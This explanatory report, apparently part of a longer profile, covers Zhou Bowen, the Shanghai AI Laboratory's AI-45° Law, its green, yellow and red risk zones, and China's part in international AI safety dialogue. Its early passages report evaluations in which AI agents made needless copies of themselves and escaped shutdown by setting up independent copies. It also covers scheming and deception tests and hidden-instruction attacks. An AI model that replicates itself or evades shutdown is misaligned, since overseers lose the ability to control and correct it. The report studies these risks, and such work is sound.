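An experiment with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had better results. The researchers let agents rewrite their own guiding instructions after reading the site, then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models. The success rate of attacks using hidden instructions then fell by 3 to 20 percentage points across the four models. However, an unusually large share of what the agents read was about safety, including 34 of the 100 most popular posts.

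The self-replication test shows how much a safety result can depend on the set-up. In the 2025 version, described in the previous section, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b did badly and Claude Sonnet 4 did well. For the update, Liu and colleagues added a process that kept shutting copies down, and the ranking reversed. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials, and Qwen-2.5-72b did so in none.

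Misbehaviour is also hard to define in the new version. The instructions told the agents to keep their service available, and the only complete solution was to set up an independent copy that the shutdowns couldn't reach. Liu and colleagues call this an "escape", but an agent that escaped had also done its job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of trials, the highest rate. The number of needless copies is better evidence of danger than the escapes, because nobody asked for the needless copies.

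### How the zones work

The laboratory's researchers draw the lines for each risk by asking where someone might use a model, who or what could cause harm with it, and which abilities the harm would require. An unacceptable outcome becomes the red line, and a realistic scenario that could lead to it becomes the yellow line. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone and is fit for ordinary release with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs extra safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone is subject to the suspension described in the previous section.

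The 2025 risk report applied this scheme to 18 models in seven areas, and found none in the red zone.

| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 | Tested again in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
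| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion | None given | No |

These ratings involve a good deal of judgment. The researchers said they would need to study possible biological and chemical threats in detail before claiming more about those risks. They gave collusion no zone because it is a risk to society as a whole, which nobody can assess solely from the relation between a model's capability and its risk. The 2026 update drops the zone ratings from its overview table, so readers can't easily tell whether any model has moved from green to yellow. Liu and colleagues conclude only that current risks are manageable. They acknowledge that their tests may not reveal everything a model can do for a determined attacker, so a green rating could be too generous.

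Zhou's page at Tsinghua describes the 2025 report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but names none.

The remedy for a yellow rating is hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer control the release or add safeguards that users can't remove. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 open models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The Shanghai laboratory also publishes open models. Concordia AI has since worked on this problem with another partner, the Chinese developer Z.AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from only those two organisations.

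### Do the zones measure distance from the 45° line?

A zone records which side of a threshold a model is on for one danger, so it doesn't measure the overall balance between safety and capability that the 45° line concerns. For example, the 2025 report rates all 18 models green for cyber offence, yet its charts of safety against capability put Llama-3.1-8b and DeepSeek-R1, the two examples from the previous section, far apart.

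The charts look more like Zhou's graph than the zones do, but they compare different models at one moment. To find a slope over time, the researchers would need to repeat the same tests, and they have changed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.417 on the 2025 test of autonomous hacking, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335 on the 2026 version. The lower score does not show that Anthropic's models had become worse at hacking, because the laboratory had added 17 harder scenarios to the test and reweighted its parts. Researchers have good reason to replace tests that models are starting to master, but each change removes the common scale that the 45° line requires. This is less of a problem for a threshold, provided that the new tests still establish whether a model can do the dangerous task.

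## What has Zhou said about governance and international cooperation?

The red and yellow lines in the 2024 paper on the AI-45° Law come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in October 2023, and the fifth took place in April 2026.

Zhou's laboratory has taken part in international dialogue on AI safety more visibly than Zhou himself. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI lists two of the laboratory's scientists, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, as signatories of the September 2024 statement from Venice. They are also the first two names on the 2024 paper. The page doesn't list Zhou as a signatory of the Venice statement or mention him in its account of the meeting.

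### The Shanghai meeting

Zhou attended the fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. His laboratory hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series. The subject was deception, and the signatories warned that some AI systems are already able and inclined to undermine their makers' efforts to keep them safe and under control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's conferences, notes that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such risks in the future.

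The signatories wanted developers to be required to demonstrate the safety of advanced models through rigorous evaluation, red teaming, and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted countries to agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate the standards and verification. Finally, they asked for more work on systems that are safe by design, which is close to Zhou's slogan, "Make Safe AI".

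Despite the resemblance, Zhou probably did not sign the statement. Concordia AI names many of the signatories, including "research scientists" from the Shanghai laboratory, but not Zhou, and it would be strange to mention the staff and leave out the director of a host institution. No remarks by him at the meeting appear to be public either. He may have preferred to stay neutral as a host, or disagreed with part of the text. Political caution is a less likely explanation, because Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, did sign.

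Zhou is also absent from both accounts cited here of the April 2026 London meeting, which dealt with attacks that AI makes easier. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the meeting's statement, in which the participants predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these into a legal compact instead of relying only on voluntary promises. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders of the series as signatories.

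### The conversation with Geoffrey Hinton

On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended, Zhou talked on stage with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) places the conversation in the conference's plenary session on the frontiers of science.

The press mostly reported Hinton's remarks. Zhang (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai*, reports him saying that chatbots that handle images as well as text are already conscious, and that people deny this because they misunderstand words like "experience". He also suggested developing separate training methods for intelligence and for kindness, so that countries could share methods for kindness even while competing over intelligence.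 Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) quotes him more cautiously at the same conference, saying the two sets of techniques "may be moderately independent".

Zhou's only remark in Zhang's account is that AI models already forecast events such as typhoons better than traditional physics-based simulations do, so the exchange is no evidence that he shares Hinton's views on consciousness or kindness. In his keynote speech at the same session, Zhou repeated that safety should improve with capability, and applied this to the fourth level of his scale of AGI, which he called "Architect". A system at that level would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou argued that it should have an evolving ability to reflect, to keep it safe.

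If the techniques for making AI kind are separate from those for making it smarter, as Hinton suggested, a country can publish them without helping its rivals build more capable models. This matters for the AI-45° Law because the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1 for safety and general ability together, and a method that improves both is harder to share with a competitor.

Hinton also doubted that methods for training kindness would keep working as intelligence grows. He compared them to Newton's laws, which work well at low speeds but fail near the speed of light. If he is right, safety may not improve steadily, because a method could work for years and then fail once models passed a certain level of ability, undoing much of the earlier progress.

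### Climbing a mountain

Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, reported an interview that Zhou gave to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, and other media at WAIC in July 2026. Zhou said that people used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain. Each step up needs a safe foothold, he said, and climbers must not ignore the risks to reach the top or stand still for the sake of safety.

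A climber needs safety to make any progress, whereas in a tug-of-war one side gains only what the other loses. The climbing comparison is stricter than the AI-45° Law in one respect. A climber has to check every step, while the law tolerates short periods when safety falls behind. The comparison doesn't help in the hardest case, when nobody can find a safe foothold, because Zhou's advice then supports both waiting and not waiting.

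In the same interview, Zhou divided the risks of AI into two kinds. Some come from AI as a tool, such as its skill at hacking, which can also be used to repair the weaknesses it finds. Others come from AI as a "cognitive agent" (认知主体), whose limits are uncertain in the short, medium and long term. He compared the second kind to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people when it grows up. The two kinds need different remedies, because controlling who has access to a model helps against criminals but not if the model itself is the problem. He also spoke much more plainly about loss of control in this interview than in his 2024 plenary speech.

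He then used Hinton as an example of an expert who got things wrong. In 2015–2016 Hinton predicted that AI would put radiologists out of work within five years, and he has recently admitted his mistake. Zhou said Hinton had overestimated the speed of the technology and underestimated how closely it is tied to social institutions. He concluded that governance is necessary because experts make such misjudgments. The example only partly supports that conclusion. Radiologists kept their jobs without anyone drawing up a plan for AI, so the example could equally suggest that existing institutions cope better than experts expect.

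Zhou praised China's role in global AI governance. He said that the country leads across the whole field, from talent and computing power to models and applications, and that Chinese scholars have growing influence in international discussions. He also said that China's leaders have kept to "coordinating development and security" with rare consistency, while American policy shifts back and forth between the two parties and European countries disagree with one another.

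### Handing over decisions

Zhou had given a more exact rule on 17 July, at the close of the conference's main forum. According to Jiemian News' *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026), he summed up the discussion by saying that AI can act on people's behalf but can't take responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over agency to AI faster than they can verify it.

Like the AI-45° Law, this second point requires that one thing not get ahead of another, but it is easier to apply because nobody has to put safety and capability on a common scale or work out the angle between them. Suppose a hospital has an AI system that can prescribe drugs. Tests show that it is reliable with common antibiotics, but nobody has tested it properly on drugs for children. Under Zhou's rule, the hospital could let it prescribe the antibiotics and have a doctor decide on everything else. If a more capable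 version arrived the next month, the hospital would need new tests before handing over more decisions.

The rule is also stricter than the AI-45° Law, because "never" allows no temporary lapse, while the law applies over the long run. However, the rule limits how people use AI, not how fast developers build it, and it depends heavily on what counts as verification. The laboratory's own tests of self-replication show that verification is difficult, because the best and worst models swapped places when the researchers changed the set-up.

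### Shared tests and a standards committee

Zhou was most specific about international cooperation in TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026), a short profile published in August. He argued that China and the United States don't need identical governance systems so long as they share testing methods and promptly report incidents to each other. He also said safety is "not a brake on AI innovation" but part of the infrastructure that lets innovations move from demonstrations into real use.

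This is a smaller request than the one in the Shanghai statement, whose signatories wanted agreed red lines and an international body to help verify them. It may therefore be more realistic. Yicai's *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), an editorial from a Chinese business news outlet, notes that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed controlling AI through international agreements. Laboratories could exchange many tests without a treaty. Incident reports are harder to share, since a report on how a model escaped its safeguards would also show a rival government where those safeguards are weak. Some tests are also hard to share, because a good test on biological weapons contains dangerous knowledge. Sharing would not by itself oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

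Since March 2026, Zhou has chaired a new working group at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TIME's profile says he is helping to shape how people measure the risks of the most advanced AI "before they become crises", and that the group builds on the laboratory's risk framework and its evaluations of Chinese and Western models. The profile doesn't name the group or mention any draft standards.

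A standards group could get many developers to use the same tests and keep using them, which the AI-45° Law requires and the laboratory has not achieved alone. But there is a conflict of interest, because the director of a laboratory that builds models now chairs a group that may help decide which tests count. Outside reviewers, including foreign ones, would make the results easier to trust, and involving them would fit Zhou's own proposal to share methods.

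### How officials have received the law

The clearest official praise came from Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. Concordia AI reported that he presented the AI-45° Law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety at WAIC in July 2025, during the conference's first plenary session devoted explicitly to AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association organised the session. This coalition of institutions presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and Huo confirmed that its founders had government support.

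Huo praised the AI-45° Law in a speech but, in Concordia AI's account, did not propose that regulators measure anyone against the 45° line. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that the government probably backs the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is innovation for economic growth. A memorable principle developed in China is useful for taking part in those discussions.

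State media have used the law in a similar way. Xinhua Silk Road described Lu Chaochao's presentation of it at an international conference as "a Chinese solution" and reported a positive response abroad. This is good evidence that the state likes promoting the idea internationally, but much weaker evidence that foreign scientists have adopted it, because the agency has an interest in reporting foreign approval.

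### Do his statements show what he believes?

Zhou's praise of China's policy may be sincere, but it is almost no evidence of what he believes. He runs a state-backed laboratory and would surely have praised the policy even if he didn't believe what he was saying. Hardly anyone in his job would tell a Shanghai newspaper that the leadership's strategy was inconsistent.

The remark that safety is no brake also isn't very revealing, because the idea is common in China. The scientist Gong Ke told Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, in October 2026 that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger, and that nobody should halt progress by demanding absolute safety. The proposal to share tests has an official precedent too. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which WAIC released in July 2025, includes shared platforms for safety testing and a global system for exchanging information on threats.

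Zhou's other statements go further than his position required, such as when he said that safety lags far behind, criticised companies for adding guardrails late, and compared AI to a young tiger. His rule about handing over agency goes only partly beyond what his position required. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati drew attention to an essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference. The essay seems to treat human control as including the preservation of human judgment and power. Zhou's point about responsibility fits that broad meaning, while his demand that verification come first is closer to the concerns of alignment researchers.

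Zhou stands to gain if the country decides that safety is neglected, because a laboratory known for safety research would then be likely to receive more money and influence. But people often sincerely believe things that also benefit their employers, and some of the laboratory's conduct is hard to explain as publicity. It has published tests in which Chinese models, including Alibaba's, behaved badly. Zhou also clearly wants AI to advance. In the mountain-climbing interview he launched a platform meant to take scientists from hypothesis to physical experiment, and he looked forward to a time when society reorganises production around AI, as factories once did around steam. Most likely he means both halves of his principle, and takes severe risks seriously without thinking they are a reason to stop.

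### Zhou and the calls for a pause

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than Zhou. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from MIRI, an American institute that favours halting work on superintelligence, includes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng and Huang Tiejun both signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. Prominent Chinese scientists could therefore support a pause, at least in 2023, which makes Zhou's silence on the idea more informative. In his 2024 speech, Zhou cited a different 2023 letter that did not ask anyone to stop.

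Chinese officials have also talked about stopping AI, in a more limited sense. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That means keeping the ability to stop in reserve, much like the laboratory's framework, which provides for suspension when a model crosses a red line. Supporters of a pause want to stop before a model crosses any such line.

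According to Yicai, by September 2026 the leading American developers Anthropic and OpenAI had also publicly called for slower development at the frontier, although both released new models on 22 September. The editorial advised against slowing down and compared the fear of losing control of AI to early fears of steam engines and cars. Zhou also opposes slowing down, but he thinks the danger of losing control is real.

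Zhou and supporters of a pause disagree largely about whether safety can catch up while capability keeps advancing. Zhou proposes giving safety more resources, which will work if the field mainly lacks resources. It will work less well if researchers mainly need time, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many people work on them. On the other hand, a pause would waste some of the extra time if researchers can learn how to control a more capable system only by studying one. Zhou has not said publicly which of these possibilities he thinks is closer to the truth.

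His rule about verification does imply one kind of slowdown. If testing falls behind, developers may go on building, but everyone else should wait before trusting the new systems with more decisions. That works only while somebody can make users wait, and nobody can do that with an open-weight model. The London signatories singled out open-weight releases as a case where delay is especially important. In July 2026, Fan and Jiang reported Zhou's view that open and closed models both have value and that companies should choose between them according to their business model.
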